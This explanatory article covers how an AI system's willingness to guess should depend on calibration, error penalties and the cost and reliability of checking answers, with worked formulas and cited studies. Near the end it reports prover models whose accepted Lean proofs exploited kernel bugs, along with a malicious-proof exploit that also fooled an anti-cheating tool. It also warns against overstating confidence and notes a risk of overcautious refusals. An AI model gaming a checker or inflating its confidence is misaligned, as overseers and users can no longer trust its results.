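# Matching an AI system's willingness to guess to how easily its answers can be checked

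## Guessing, abstaining and checking: the basic ideas

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write a fluent answer to almost any question, whether or not it has good grounds for one. Someone therefore has to decide when it should answer and when it should say that it does not know. That decision depends on how likely the answer is to be right and how much harm a wrong one would do. It may also depend on how easily the person who receives the answer can find out if it is wrong.

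Suppose three people ask the same model for help. A programmer wants a fix for a function that misreads dates, and the project has a test suite, a set of small programs that run the code and compare its output with the correct output. A lawyer wants a court decision that supports a particular argument, and can look up any citation the model gives. A patient wants to know which of two drugs to take, and only a specialist could judge the answer. In each case the model has one candidate answer and estimates a 40% chance that it is right. Should the model give all three answers?

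If the 40% estimate is accurate, about six in ten answers of each kind will be wrong. The programmer will discover a wrong answer when a test fails a few seconds later, and the lawyer will discover one if they search and find nothing, but the patient may never find out.

### Confidence and calibration

The 40% is the model's *confidence*, written p, which is its own estimate of the probability that its answer is correct. Developers can read this estimate off the probabilities the model assigns to its possible next words, or ask the model to rate its answer in a separate step. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, used both methods with four models and found that the ratings in words were worse at predicting which answers were correct.

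*Calibration* is the agreement between stated confidence and how often answers given with that confidence are right. Of the answers to which a well-calibrated model attaches 70%, it gets 70% right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, explain the idea with a weather forecaster, an analogy inspired by the statistician Philip Dawid: on the days with a 30% forecast, it should rain about 30% of the time. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give the exact condition, which in the present notation reads

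Pr(answer correct | stated confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

Real models fall short of perfect calibration by some margin. The usual measure of this shortfall is expected calibration error. It is calculated by sorting answers into bins by confidence, finding the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averaging the gaps, with more weight for fuller bins. Calibration is a property of a batch of answers, so one wrong answer given with 70% confidence is not evidence of poor calibration.

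### Abstention, coverage and the price of an error

*Abstention* means declining to give an answer. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), describes a spectrum from a flat "I don't know" to partial abstentions, in which the model disclaims knowledge but still offers a guess. A hedged guess still gives the user something to act on, so it should be counted as an answer.

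In *selective prediction*, a system answers only when it is confident enough. The idea dates from the 1950s, and *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied it to modern image classifiers. The results are described by *coverage*, the share of questions the system answers, and *selective risk*, the share of those answers that are wrong. With C correct answers and E errors on N questions, coverage is (C + E)/N and selective risk is E/(C + E).

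Kumaran and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 1,000 four-option questions, first without and then with an option to abstain. Without the option, the model got 63.7% right. With it, the model answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% wrongly, and abstained on the other 56.6%. Coverage was thus 43.4%, and selective risk was about 31%, compared with 36% when the model could not abstain. This rather small improvement came with a drop of more than half in the number of correct answers.

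Whether that was a good trade depends on how much harm errors do. The *error penalty*, λ, is the loss from a wrong answer that somebody acts on, on a scale where a correct answer scores 1 and an abstention scores 0. With λ = 3, one wrong answer cancels the gain from three correct ones. The penalty varies with context. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. The penalty can also vary within one task. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, a study of scientific claims, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) assume that endorsing an unsupported claim does more harm than rejecting a sound one. A single λ ignores such differences, which is acceptable as long as the errors are of roughly the same kind.

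The *answering threshold*, t, is the lowest confidence at which answering is better than abstaining. It rises with the penalty, λ. If nobody checks the answer first, t equals λ/(1 + λ), or 75% for λ = 3.

### Good estimates and bad policies

A perfectly calibrated model can still choose poorly when to answer. Suppose a model answers ten questions, five that are easy for it and five that are hard, and gets four of the easy ones and one of the hard ones right. If it assigns 80% confidence to each easy answer and 20% to each hard one, it is perfectly calibrated on these questions.

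Now let λ = 2. If the model answers everything, it gains 5 points for its five right answers and loses 10 for its five wrong ones, for a total of −5. If it answers only the easy questions, it gains 4 points for four right answers and loses 2 for one wrong answer, for a total of +2 at 50% coverage and 20% selective risk. If it abstains on all ten questions, it scores 0, which is still better than answering everything. The confidence figures are the same in all three cases. Only the *answering policy*, the rule that turns a confidence figure into an answer or an abstention, differs. How well a policy scores depends on λ. If λ = 0, as in a quiz with no deduction for mistakes, answering everything beats answering only the easy questions by 5 points to 4.

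Two more models, B and C, give exactly the same ten answers as the first, A, and differ only in the confidence they attach.

| Model | Confidence on the easy five (4 right) | Confidence on the hard five (1 right) | Well calibrated? | Can a cutoff separate easy from hard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | Yes | Yes |
| B | 99% | 90% | No | Yes |
| C | 50% | 50% | Yes | No |

Model B is overconfident. Its average confidence is 94.5%, but only half its answers are right, a calibration error of 44.5 percentage points. It still ranks the answers exactly as A does, so with a cutoff of 95% it answers the easy five and scores the same +2. But it scores worse if someone calculates the cutoff from the stakes and assumes B's confidence figures are accurate. For λ = 2 the cutoff is 67%, all ten of B's answers clear it, and the score falls to −5. Model C is right half the time, as its confidence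 figures indicate, but those figures don't help in choosing which questions to answer. At λ = 2, its best option is to abstain on every question.

Medical statisticians often encounter models like model B. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) describes models that rank patients correctly by risk but consistently overestimate the probability of disease. It cites a review that found ranking measures for 63% of published models but calibration measures for only 36%.

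Geifman and El-Yaniv noted that ranking answers by confidence is enough to choose which ones to release. Rabanser and Papernot pointed out that a correction therefore doesn't change which answers are selected if it raises or lowers the confidence figures but keeps their order. Temperature scaling, the most common correction, can change the order slightly when there are more than two options. In their tests on a standard set of images, it made confidence more accurate but barely improved selection. Averaging five separately trained networks, which does reorder the answers, helped most.

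Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) found something similar with text in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* They trained a separate selector to judge the answers of Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, and compared it with a filter on the model's own calibrated confidence. On trivia questions, the selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. Because the selector ranked answers better, the system could answer more questions and get a smaller share of its answers wrong, which changing the cutoff alone would be unlikely to achieve. On a second set of questions, though, the selector scored below a system that always abstains.

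In practice, poor calibration and poor ranking often occur together. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) covers 25 medical conditions and reports that where calibration on the rarer outcome was poor, setting uncertain cases aside tended to improve performance only slightly or even reduce it. Calibration error is therefore a reasonable warning sign of poor ranking, though the two are logically separate.

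Some evidence also suggests that confidence and policy are separable inside actual models. Kumaran and colleagues inferred from GPT-4o's abstentions that it had an implicit threshold of about 77% confidence, at which it was as likely to abstain as to answer. This threshold is not a fixed trait of the model, because the instructions had urged caution and warned, falsely, that some questions might have no correct option. In a second model, Gemma 3 27B, they strengthened or weakened an internal signal of confidence, which moved the abstention rate between 7.0% and 66.5%. They estimate that about two thirds of the effect came from changed confidence and a quarter from a changed rule for using it. That split comes from a statistical model of behavior, and they do not claim that the network contains two matching parts.

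Commercial models also differ in how readily they guess. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues report that OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly every question and gets more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors, but o4-mini scores slightly higher when only right answers are counted.

### Which abstentions are at issue

A model may decline to answer for reasons that have nothing to do with its odds of being right. Wen and colleagues group the reasons by whether they come from the query, the model's knowledge or human values, and Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, wrote matched questions for each group. One asks when the film *Casino Royale* came out, which has no single answer because more than one film has that title. Adding "2006" makes it answerable. A request for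 a tutorial on picking a front-door lock can be answered, but a model may refuse because of what the user could do with the answer. For missing knowledge, they ask who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, an invented novel, though that question arguably has no answer either. A clearer example, from Kalai and colleagues, is the birthday of a person whose date of birth never appeared in the training text. Somebody could look it up, but the model does not have it.

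The problem of the three 40% answers arises only when a system abstains because it lacks knowledge. When it abstains to avoid harm, a better chance of being right doesn't justify answering, because lock-picking instructions that work are worse than ones that fail. When a question has no answer, p is undefined. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one, a dog owner states a drug's dose per kilogram and asks how much to administer, but leaves out the dog's weight. A sensible reply is to ask for the weight, which no confidence threshold would make a system do.

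Inside a model, refusing for lack of knowledge and refusing on safety grounds are partly linked. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared how a model's internal activity shifts in each case. At their closest, the two shifts scored between 0.70 and 0.79 across six models, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. A simple classifier trained to spot safety refusals also spotted knowledge refusals with 80 to 86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals spotted safety refusals with only 58 to 63% accuracy. Itai and colleagues likewise found that pushing a model toward one type of abstention affected the others. Training a model to guess less may therefore make it refuse harmless requests, and training it to guess more may weaken its safety refusals, so developers should check for these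 effects.

### Checkability

When a question has a right answer, the *checkability* of a model's answer is how easily and reliably a given person or program can find out whether it is right.

Part of how easily an answer can be checked is its *checking cost*, c, which is the time, money or effort one check takes, measured on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1. If the test suite takes five seconds and a working fix saves the programmer an hour, c is about 0.001. If the lawyer needs three minutes to look up a citation that would have taken an hour to find, c is 0.05. For the patient, an appointment with a specialist may cost as much as the answer is worth, which makes c 1 or more. Actual checking costs vary at least this widely. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) puts them between milliseconds for trivia and hours for formal proofs or expert review of medical decisions.

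A check's reliability matters separately, because the check can pass a wrong answer (false acceptance) or fail a right one (false rejection). *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) presents a method that picks among checkers of different price and quality while keeping the rates of both errors below set limits. A test suite that passes one in twenty bad fixes has a false-acceptance rate of 5%. Looking up a citation shows whether the case exists, but the lawyer must read the decision to learn whether it supports the argument.

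How easy an answer is to check is separate from how easy it is to produce. In his essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei notes that a sudoku puzzle takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check, while a new diet can be proposed in a sentence but takes years to verify. He adds that preparation can make checking easier, as when an answer key or a good set of test cases turns a tedious check into a trivial one. The same date fix is easy to check for a programmer with a test suite and much harder for one who has to read the code line by line.

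A developer who wants the model to treat the three 40% answers differently can change its confidence estimates or its thresholds for answering. In the first case, the model could assign a higher figure to the date fix than to the drug because a mistake in the fix will soon be noticed, even though the two are equally likely to be right. In the second, it could keep both estimates at 40% but require less confidence to give the fix than to name a drug. Both approaches can lead to the same answer. A model that inflates 40% to 60% and answers above 50% gives the fix, and so does a model that keeps 40% and answers above 30%. Only the confidence figure the programmer sees is different. Should the estimate, the threshold, or both depend on how easily the answer can be checked?

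## Working out when a guess is worth giving

Only the threshold should depend on checkability. A short calculation shows why, by comparing the user's expected gain from an answer with their gain from an "I don't know". A correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0, and an unnoticed error −λ. For the lawyer looking for a court decision, suppose that looking up a citation subtracts c = 0.05 from the score, and that λ = 9, meaning that citing a nonexistent decision in court does nine times as much harm as a good citation does good.

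### When nobody checks

If the lawyer copies the citation into a brief without looking it up, they gain 1 with probability p and lose λ with probability 1 − p. On average, the answer is worth

p − (1 − p)λ,

which is above 0 when

p > λ/(1 + λ).

For λ = 9, the threshold is 0.90. A guess with a 40% chance of being right is worth 0.4 − 0.6 × 9 = −5, so the model should abstain.

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule of this kind for pattern-recognition systems, and engineers still call it Chow's rule. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule on a different scale, with a penalty of 1 for an error, 0 for a correct answer and a fixed r for an abstention. The system answers when its confidence exceeds 1 − r. On the scale used here, a right answer scores 1 point more than abstaining and 1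 + λ points more than a wrong answer, so r is 1/(1 + λ) and the two thresholds are the same.

A slightly misplaced threshold does little harm. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that the expected loss from a wrong choice is (1 + λ) times the distance between p and the threshold. With λ = 9, the threshold is 90%, so answering at 85% confidence loses an average of 0.5 compared with abstaining, while answering at 40% loses 5.

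The rule also assumes that an abstention leaves users as well off as they would be without the system, which may not be true. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), 259 clinicians chose treatments for patients with acute breathing problems, using written case descriptions. When an AI tool withheld a prediction and displayed a notice that it was deferring to them, the clinicians omitted a needed treatment 42% of the time, against 31% when they worked without the tool. Some of them may have read the deferral as a sign that the condition was absent. If abstaining is worth a instead of 0, the threshold becomes (λ + a)/(1 + λ). For λ = 9 and a = −0.5, it falls from 0.90 to 0.85.

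### When the user can check

Now suppose that the lawyer looks up every citation and that the lookup always exposes a wrong one. A right answer is worth 1 − c. A wrong one costs only c, because the lawyer discards it and is back where an "I don't know" would have left them. On average the answer is worth

p(1 − c) − (1 − p)c = p − c,

so the model should answer when p > c. The penalty has dropped out of the formula because no wrong citation reaches the court. With c = 0.05 the threshold is 0.05, and the 40% guess that would have lost 5 points unchecked gains 0.35.

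Some answers don't deserve a check. Checking is worth p − c and trusting is worth p − (1 − p)λ, so the user should check rather than trust when

c < (1 − p)λ,

that is, when the check costs less than the expected harm of an unnoticed error. For the lawyer this holds until p reaches 1 − c/λ, or about 99.4%. If users always choose the better of the two, an answer is worth giving as soon as p exceeds either c or λ/(1 + λ). The threshold is therefore

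t = min(c, λ/(1 + λ)).

For the patient choosing between two drugs, c is 1 or more. Since λ/(1 + λ) is always below 1, a check this burdensome does not lower the threshold.

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, proved that the same three-way split is optimal for systems that combine an automatic score with a reliable but more resource-intensive check. The system should reject an answer with a low score, run the check when the score is in the middle, and accept an answer with a high score unchecked. Their proof assumes that the score is calibrated, but they note that a useful score must also separate right answers from wrong ones.

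Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to treat, test or wait. The physicians Pauker and Kassirer showed that when a test is available, the single threshold for treatment is replaced by two, one for testing and one for treating without a test. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) gives estimates for patients who have HIV and may have tuberculosis. For a stable hospital patient, the threshold for treatment is a 79.6% probability of tuberculosis if no test is available. With a rapid genetic test, the doctor should start testing at 8.2% and treat without testing only above 97%. For an unstable patient, the three figures fall to 3.4%, 0.08% and 23%, because delaying treatment is more dangerous.

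Few users can be sure that a model is good enough to trust unchecked. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates when checking saves time in office work. Suppose an AI-written draft takes 5 minutes on average to check, and an error takes 10 minutes to repair if found then but 600 to deal with once the draft has gone out. Checking then saves time overall if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. To establish with 95% confidence that a model's error rate is below that, someone would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

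*Honesty over Accuracy* uses λ for both the consequences of an error and the effort of verification. It is better to separate them, because the user spends effort c on every answer they check, right or wrong, while λ applies only to the errors that get through. A hospital that buys a faster tool for looking up drug doses lowers c, so its system can offer more guesses to staff who use the tool, even though a wrong dose is as dangerous as before.

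### When checks miss errors or users skip them

A hurried lawyer may find the decision but not notice that it fails to support the argument. Suppose the check catches a share d of errors and never rejects a right answer. An answer that the user checks is then worth

p − c − (1 − p)(1 − d)λ,

and the threshold is

t = (c + (1 − d)λ)/(1 + (1 − d)λ).

If the check misses one error in ten, d is 0.9 and the threshold t is 0.95/1.9 = 0.50, ten times its value for a perfect check.

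*Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives a more general version of the formula for medical tests, which allows for tests that miss real disease. Here, the equivalent is a check that wrongly rejects a share f of right answers, and the 1 in the denominator becomes 1 − f. With f = 0.1, the lawyer's threshold rises a little further, to 0.53. Under the formula, the tuberculosis test lowers the threshold so much because tests of this type wrongly flag few people without the disease, only 2 to 4% according to de Rooij and colleagues.

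Now suppose that the check is perfect but only a share q of users carry it out, while the rest trust the answer. The average value is q(p − c) + (1 − q)(p − (1 − p)λ), and the threshold is

t = (qc + (1 − q)λ)/(1 + (1 − q)λ).

If half of users check, t is 4.525/5.5, or about 0.82. That is not much lower than the 0.90 that applies when nobody checks.

When both failures occur together, the share of errors that nobody notices is s = 1 − qd, and the threshold is (qc + sλ)/(1 + sλ). All the earlier formulas for a fixed rate of checking are special cases of this one. The table applies it to the lawyer's numbers.

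| Situation (λ = 9, c = 0.05) | Errors unnoticed | Threshold | Value of giving a 40% guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks | 100% | 0.90 | −5.00 |
| Everyone checks, perfect check | 0% | 0.05 | +0.35 |
| Everyone checks, check misses 1 error in 100 | 1% | 0.13 | +0.30 |
| Everyone checks, check misses 1 error in 10 | 10% | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| Half of users check, perfect check | 50% | 0.82 | −2.33 |
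| Half of users check, check misses 1 error in 10 | 55% | 0.84 | −2.60 |

Small failures matter this much because the gain from a checked guess is small and the loss from an unnoticed error is large. At 40% confidence, a user who checks gains 0.35 on average and a user who doesn't loses 5, so one careless user cancels the gains of 14 careful ones. The model should therefore offer the guess only if more than 93% of users check it or, if everyone checks, only if the check catches more than 93% of errors. This makes the policy depend on evidence about how often users check.

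The first errors a check misses also raise the threshold more than later ones. When everyone checks, going from missing no errors to missing 1% of them raises the threshold by about 8 percentage points, while going from 99% to 100% raises it by less than a tenth of a point. A developer can therefore lower the threshold a great deal by removing the last few misses from a good check, but will see little change from improving a check that catches no errors until it catches half of them.

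If the system can tell which users check its answers, it should use a threshold of 0.05 for those who do and 0.90 for those who don't. With a single threshold of 0.82, it withholds useful guesses from users who check and still gives the others some answers they would be better off without. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, notes that separate thresholds help when some mistakes are worse than others or when confidence is less accurate for some kinds of case, though setting them takes more data.

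The share of users who check may also change abruptly. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) mathematically models workers who decide whether to hand a task to an AI system and how deeply to check the result. Because checking takes effort, a small change in how reliably a worker can check may abruptly change the worker's best course of action. Lijo observed something similar with an AI reviewer that had the true error rate of the drafts it was checking. It checked either fully or not at all, and it switched near the error rate at which checking became worthwhile. A slightly slower lookup tool might therefore lead many users to stop checking, and a threshold of 0.05 would no longer be safe for them.

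### Offering more than one guess

When checks are cheap, the model can offer several candidates for the user to try in turn. Suppose at most one of them is right, and write p₁, p₂ and so on for their initial probabilities. Once the first k have failed, the chance that the next one is right is

pₖ₊₁/(1 − p₁ − … − pₖ).

With a perfect check, the model should offer the next candidate as long as this chance exceeds c. Suppose it has four candidate court decisions, with a 24% chance that none is right.

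| Guess | Chance at the start | Chance once earlier guesses have failed | Change in value from adding it (c = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 40% | +0.350 |
| Second | 25% | 41.7% | +0.220 |
| Third | 10% | 28.6% | +0.083 |
| Fourth | 1% | 4% | −0.003 |

The model should offer three guesses, which together are worth about 0.65, nearly twice as much as the first alone. After the first fails, the second is slightly more likely to be right than the first was. But if the lookup misses a tenth of errors, the threshold is 0.50 and none of the four guesses reaches it, so the model should offer none.

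The rule can stop too early when many weak candidates together cover most of the possibilities. For example, a software bug might have 21 equally likely causes, one of which must be the right one. The first has a 4.8% chance, just under c = 0.05, so the rule would reject it. But testing them one by one always finds the cause and takes about 11 checks on average, so the whole search is worth about 0.45. The model should therefore also estimate whether a longer run of guesses would be worth the checking.

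Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, study a closely related puzzle in which exactly one of several boxes holds a prize. An agent can look inside a box, which shrinks the prize by a fixed proportion, or commit to a box without opening it. The best policy is to look in the likeliest remaining box until one box is probable enough to take unopened. If each look shrinks the prize by 5%, the agent should commit once a box has a 95% chance of holding it. The economist Martin Weitzman solved a classic version in which each box holds its own independent reward. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) applies his solution to deciding how many answers to draw from a language model. Drawing should stop when the expected improvement on the best answer so far is no longer worth the compute needed for another.

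### Why not always give an answer and a probability?

Instead of using a threshold, a model could always give its best answer with an accurate probability and leave the decision to the user, who knows better than the model what is at stake and how hard the answer is to check. A threshold also discards information. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that with a cutoff of 80%, confidence above 88% and confidence above 96% lead to the same decision. A user who is told "I don't know" also can't tell whether the model had a 75% guess or a 5% one.

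If reading takes no effort, an extra answer with an accurate probability can't make an ideal user worse off, because they can ignore it. There is some evidence that ordinary people also benefit from seeing probabilities. *Uncertain About Uncertainty* describes an experiment in which participants decided whether to spend part of a virtual budget on salting roads, and lost money if an unsalted road froze. Those who saw the likelihood of freezing made more accurate decisions, and trusted the forecast more, than those who saw only a single predicted temperature.

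That experiment was about a future event, while a user who asks a model for a citation or a date wants an existing fact. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* found no systematic research on how stating uncertainty about facts affects people's decisions, though it found much more on forecasts. It cites scattered results, including one in which students who did not know whether they had passed an exam were much less likely to book a vacation than students who knew, and would even pay to postpone the decision. Some users may likewise put off a decision when they see a middling probability, even if acting would be better.

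A threshold can be the better choice when reading takes effort and users make mistakes. Suppose a model has 100 answers, 30 with a 95% chance of being right and 70 with a 20% chance. The user can't check them, λ is 9, and reading each answer with its probability subtracts 0.02 points. With a threshold of 0.90, the user reads only the 30 strong answers and gains 14.4 points after the deduction for reading. If the model gives all 100, a user who ignores every weak answer gains 13. But a user who acts on one in ten of the weak answers loses 7 points on each of those seven and ends up at −36.

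The comparison reverses when the stakes are low. For a user with λ = 0.1, perhaps someone looking for ideas, each weak answer is worth 0.12 before accounting for the effort of reading it. This user would lose 7 points over the 100 questions under a threshold chosen for λ = 9.

People seem to act on weak guesses. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) had 198 people look for animals in wildlife photographs that an AI system had been too uncertain to label. Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message from the system and 61.9% when a message told them only that it had deferred. When the message also included the system's guess, accuracy fell to about 59%. Without the deferral message, showing the guess raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by 8.7 when it was wrong. People relied on the guess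 more when they were unsure themselves.

These results count more against hedged guesses than against accurate probabilities. Bondi and colleagues did not show participants a probability, and they picked photographs so that the system was right about exactly half of them. People might have ignored a guess labelled "50%".

The clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues saw a score from 0 to 100 for each diagnosis. For conditions the tool mostly got wrong, they chose the right treatment 62% of the time without the tool, 50% when they saw its scores and 55% when it withheld them. But the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold. A real system can only use its own confidence, so it would show some wrong scores and withhold more of the right ones.

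Giving a probability with every answer is better when users read and understand the figure, know what is at stake for them, and lose little by reading an answer they then ignore. An engineer comparing a few possible causes of a fault is a good example. Answering only above a confidence threshold is better when people skim, when weak answers greatly outnumber strong ones, or when the answer goes straight into a program that ignores the probability. A system can also combine the two by setting a low threshold and attaching a probability to every answer above it.

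### Why stated confidence should stay accurate

A system can get a 40% guess past the threshold by lowering the threshold or by overstating its confidence. Users see the same answer either way, but overstating the confidence deprives them of the figure they need to decide whether to check it.

In a task with λ = 1 and c = 0.2, a user should check any answer between 20% and 80% confidence and trust anything above that. If the model accurately reports 40% confidence, the user checks the guess and gains 0.2 on average. If it reports 85% instead, the user trusts the same guess without checking it and loses 0.2 on average. The guess is therefore worth giving only if the user checks it.

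Confidence also affects how thoroughly people should check. In Lijo's model, the longer someone looks for an error, the more likely they are to find it. With the figures given earlier, a draft that has a 60% chance of containing an error deserves about 21 minutes of checking, which would catch more than 98% of errors. A user who believes the chance is only 6% stops after about 10 minutes, and ten times as many errors get through. After counting the extra errors, this user loses a net 33.5 minutes per draft, despite spending about 12 fewer minutes checking. Understating confidence also wastes time, but a tenfold mistake in that direction generally wastes only about a fifth as much.

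Lijo tested part of this model with an AI reviewer that compared AI-written briefs with company filings. When the reviewer's instructions gave an error rate one-tenth of the true one, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. It let none through when the instructions gave the true rate. The experiment used a single AI model whose instructions stated the costs, so it isn't direct evidence about people.

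A correct threshold can't make up for inaccurate confidence. Wang and colleagues gave ten models questions from HLE, a very difficult exam, and applied the λ/(1 + λ) rule to the models' stated confidence. With penalties of 10 or more, the rule raised every model's average score, but all ten scores stayed below 0, so each model would have done better by never answering. Most of the models were badly overconfident. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, stated an average confidence of 85%, with a calibration error of 73 percentage points.

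Ding and colleagues built agents that estimate their confidence separately from deciding whether to search. They first corrected a model's stated confidence using questions with known answers, which cut its calibration error on a set of obscure factual questions from 61.8 to 2.9 percentage points. They then gave the model the corrected figure and the cost of searching, and let it choose between answering immediately and searching first. After further training, agents given the corrected figures outperformed agents trained without them. If the cost of searching fell, the corrected confidence in a direct answer would stay the same, and only the choice between answering and searching would need to change.

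## Judging how checkable an answer is, from proofs to medical advice

To calculate a threshold, a developer needs to know how much time and money a check takes and what share of errors get past it. They can estimate both by asking five questions about each kind of answer the system gives.

1. Who or what will check the answer, and which parts of it does the check cover?
2. How much does one check cost, compared with the value of a right answer?
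3. How soon does the result arrive?
4. What share of wrong answers pass the check?
5. If the user acts before the result arrives, how much of the damage can they undo?

Checkability should be judged for a particular person or program. An answer that "an expert could check" is uncheckable for a user who has no expert to ask. The estimated effort of checking should include putting the answer into a form the checker can handle, which sometimes takes far more work than the check itself.

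The share of errors that pass the check is usually the hardest figure to find. A developer can plant known errors and count how many the check catches, or examine a sample of passed answers with a slower, stricter check. The sample result needs careful interpretation because it measures the share of passed answers that are wrong, while the threshold depends on the share of wrong answers that pass. Suppose a system gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and the check passes all the right answers but stops 80 of the wrong ones. Only 2.2% of the answers that pass are wrong, but the check has missed 20% of the errors.

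An error found too late to undo does as much harm as one that nobody finds, so both count as missed when setting the threshold. If a check catches 90% of errors, but catches half of those only after the user has done something irreversible, 55% of errors count as missed.

### Expensive checks and missing checks

"Hard to check" covers several different problems, and they call for different remedies.

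| Why the answer is hard to check | Example | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| The check takes a lot of labor or money | Rewriting a long proof so that a program can check it | Better tools, or checking only a sample |
| Few people can do it | Whether a contract clause is valid under foreign law | Paying an expert |
| The result comes late | Whether a coating protects a bridge for 20 years | Early signs of failure, small reversible steps |
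| The check covers only part of the answer | A test suite that never runs some of the code | More tests |
| The check works in one direction only | A program can confirm that a given network has some property, but a failed search doesn't prove that no such network exists | A proof that none exists |
| A single result is weak evidence | A 70% forecast | Many similar cases |
| The check is dangerous | Whether a patient is allergic to a drug | A safer substitute test |
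| Nobody has settled what counts as right | The best name for a company | Agreeing on criteria first |
| The outcome in question never happens | How a patient who had surgery would have done without it | Averages over comparable patients |

The answers in the last two rows cannot be checked as they stand, and checking the others is slow, expensive, risky or incomplete.

If a check is expensive but possible, a developer can run it on 200 answers out of 20,000 and use the results to estimate how accurate the system's confidence is on the rest. They can also pay to check the few answers where an error would do the most harm. If no check exists, they can do neither. The threshold for unchecked answers, λ/(1 + λ), then applies, and the confidence figure is a guess extrapolated from questions whose answers somebody could check.

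### Mathematical proofs

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems can write theorems and proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, checks every step and accepts or rejects the whole proof. Flawed reasoning therefore does the user very little harm, and a system can reasonably submit proofs even if nearly all of them will fail.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models one attempt at each of 68 open conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized, with a budget of $300 per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four resolved none. Astra's other 66 attempts used computing time and reached the spending limit without a verified proof, but nobody had to read 66 flawed arguments. At a success rate of 3%, each resolution costs about $10,000 on average, so the attempts make sense for anyone who values a resolution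 at more than that.

Proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose require much more work from the checker. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a project called First Proof, in which thirty referees reviewed 39 such proofs, with two or three referees for each. The organizers would have to repeat that effort for every new system.

Lean's error rate is very low but not zero. Its July release notes (Lean, 2026) describe a bug, fixed in that release, that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including a false one. The attack worked even against Comparator, a tool designed to stop cheating. The independent checker nanoda did not have this bug but had another, and a single malicious proof could exploit both.

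Such bugs matter more when a developer trains a system to get proofs accepted, because training can reward any trick that works. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found that at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on an older bug, which let Lean report success without the kernel's normal check.

People can reduce the risk for an important result by running several checkers. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. According to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the community verified it in about a day. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two other tools confirmed that the proven theorem exactly matched the statement of the hypothesis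 in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted that statement. The essay *Asking the Right Question* (2026) points out that a person who trusts the kernel needs to check only that the Lean statement expresses the intended theorem. The kernel can't do this check, but it usually takes far less work than reading the proof.

### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

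A small mistake in translating a theorem into Lean can lead to a valid proof of the wrong theorem. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (On the number line, a set is compact if it is bounded and includes its limit points.) One version is faithful. Another omits the condition that the set is nonempty, which makes the theorem false. The third reverses the order of the quantifiers, which reduces the theorem to the statement that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as large. This is trivially true because the two points can be the same.

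Lean also has conventions that differ from ordinary arithmetic. In its natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0, and division by zero gives 0. A statement that looks right to a mathematician can therefore mean something different in Lean. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems in 13 versions of five benchmarks. They found 398 defects that a machine could certify, such as supposed theorems with counterexamples. Some versions are copies of others, so this figure isn't an error rate.

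*From 67% to 97%* (igorrivin, 2026) gives a better indication of how often AI systems make such mistakes. Aristotle, a theorem prover from the company Harmonic, produced a complete, compiled proof for 97.6% of 823 textbook problems, but stated the right theorem for only 67.3%. Asked to show that weights of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on can balance any whole number in exactly one way, it proved only that a way exists. The author reports 97.4% for his own rival tool, so he has an interest in the comparison.

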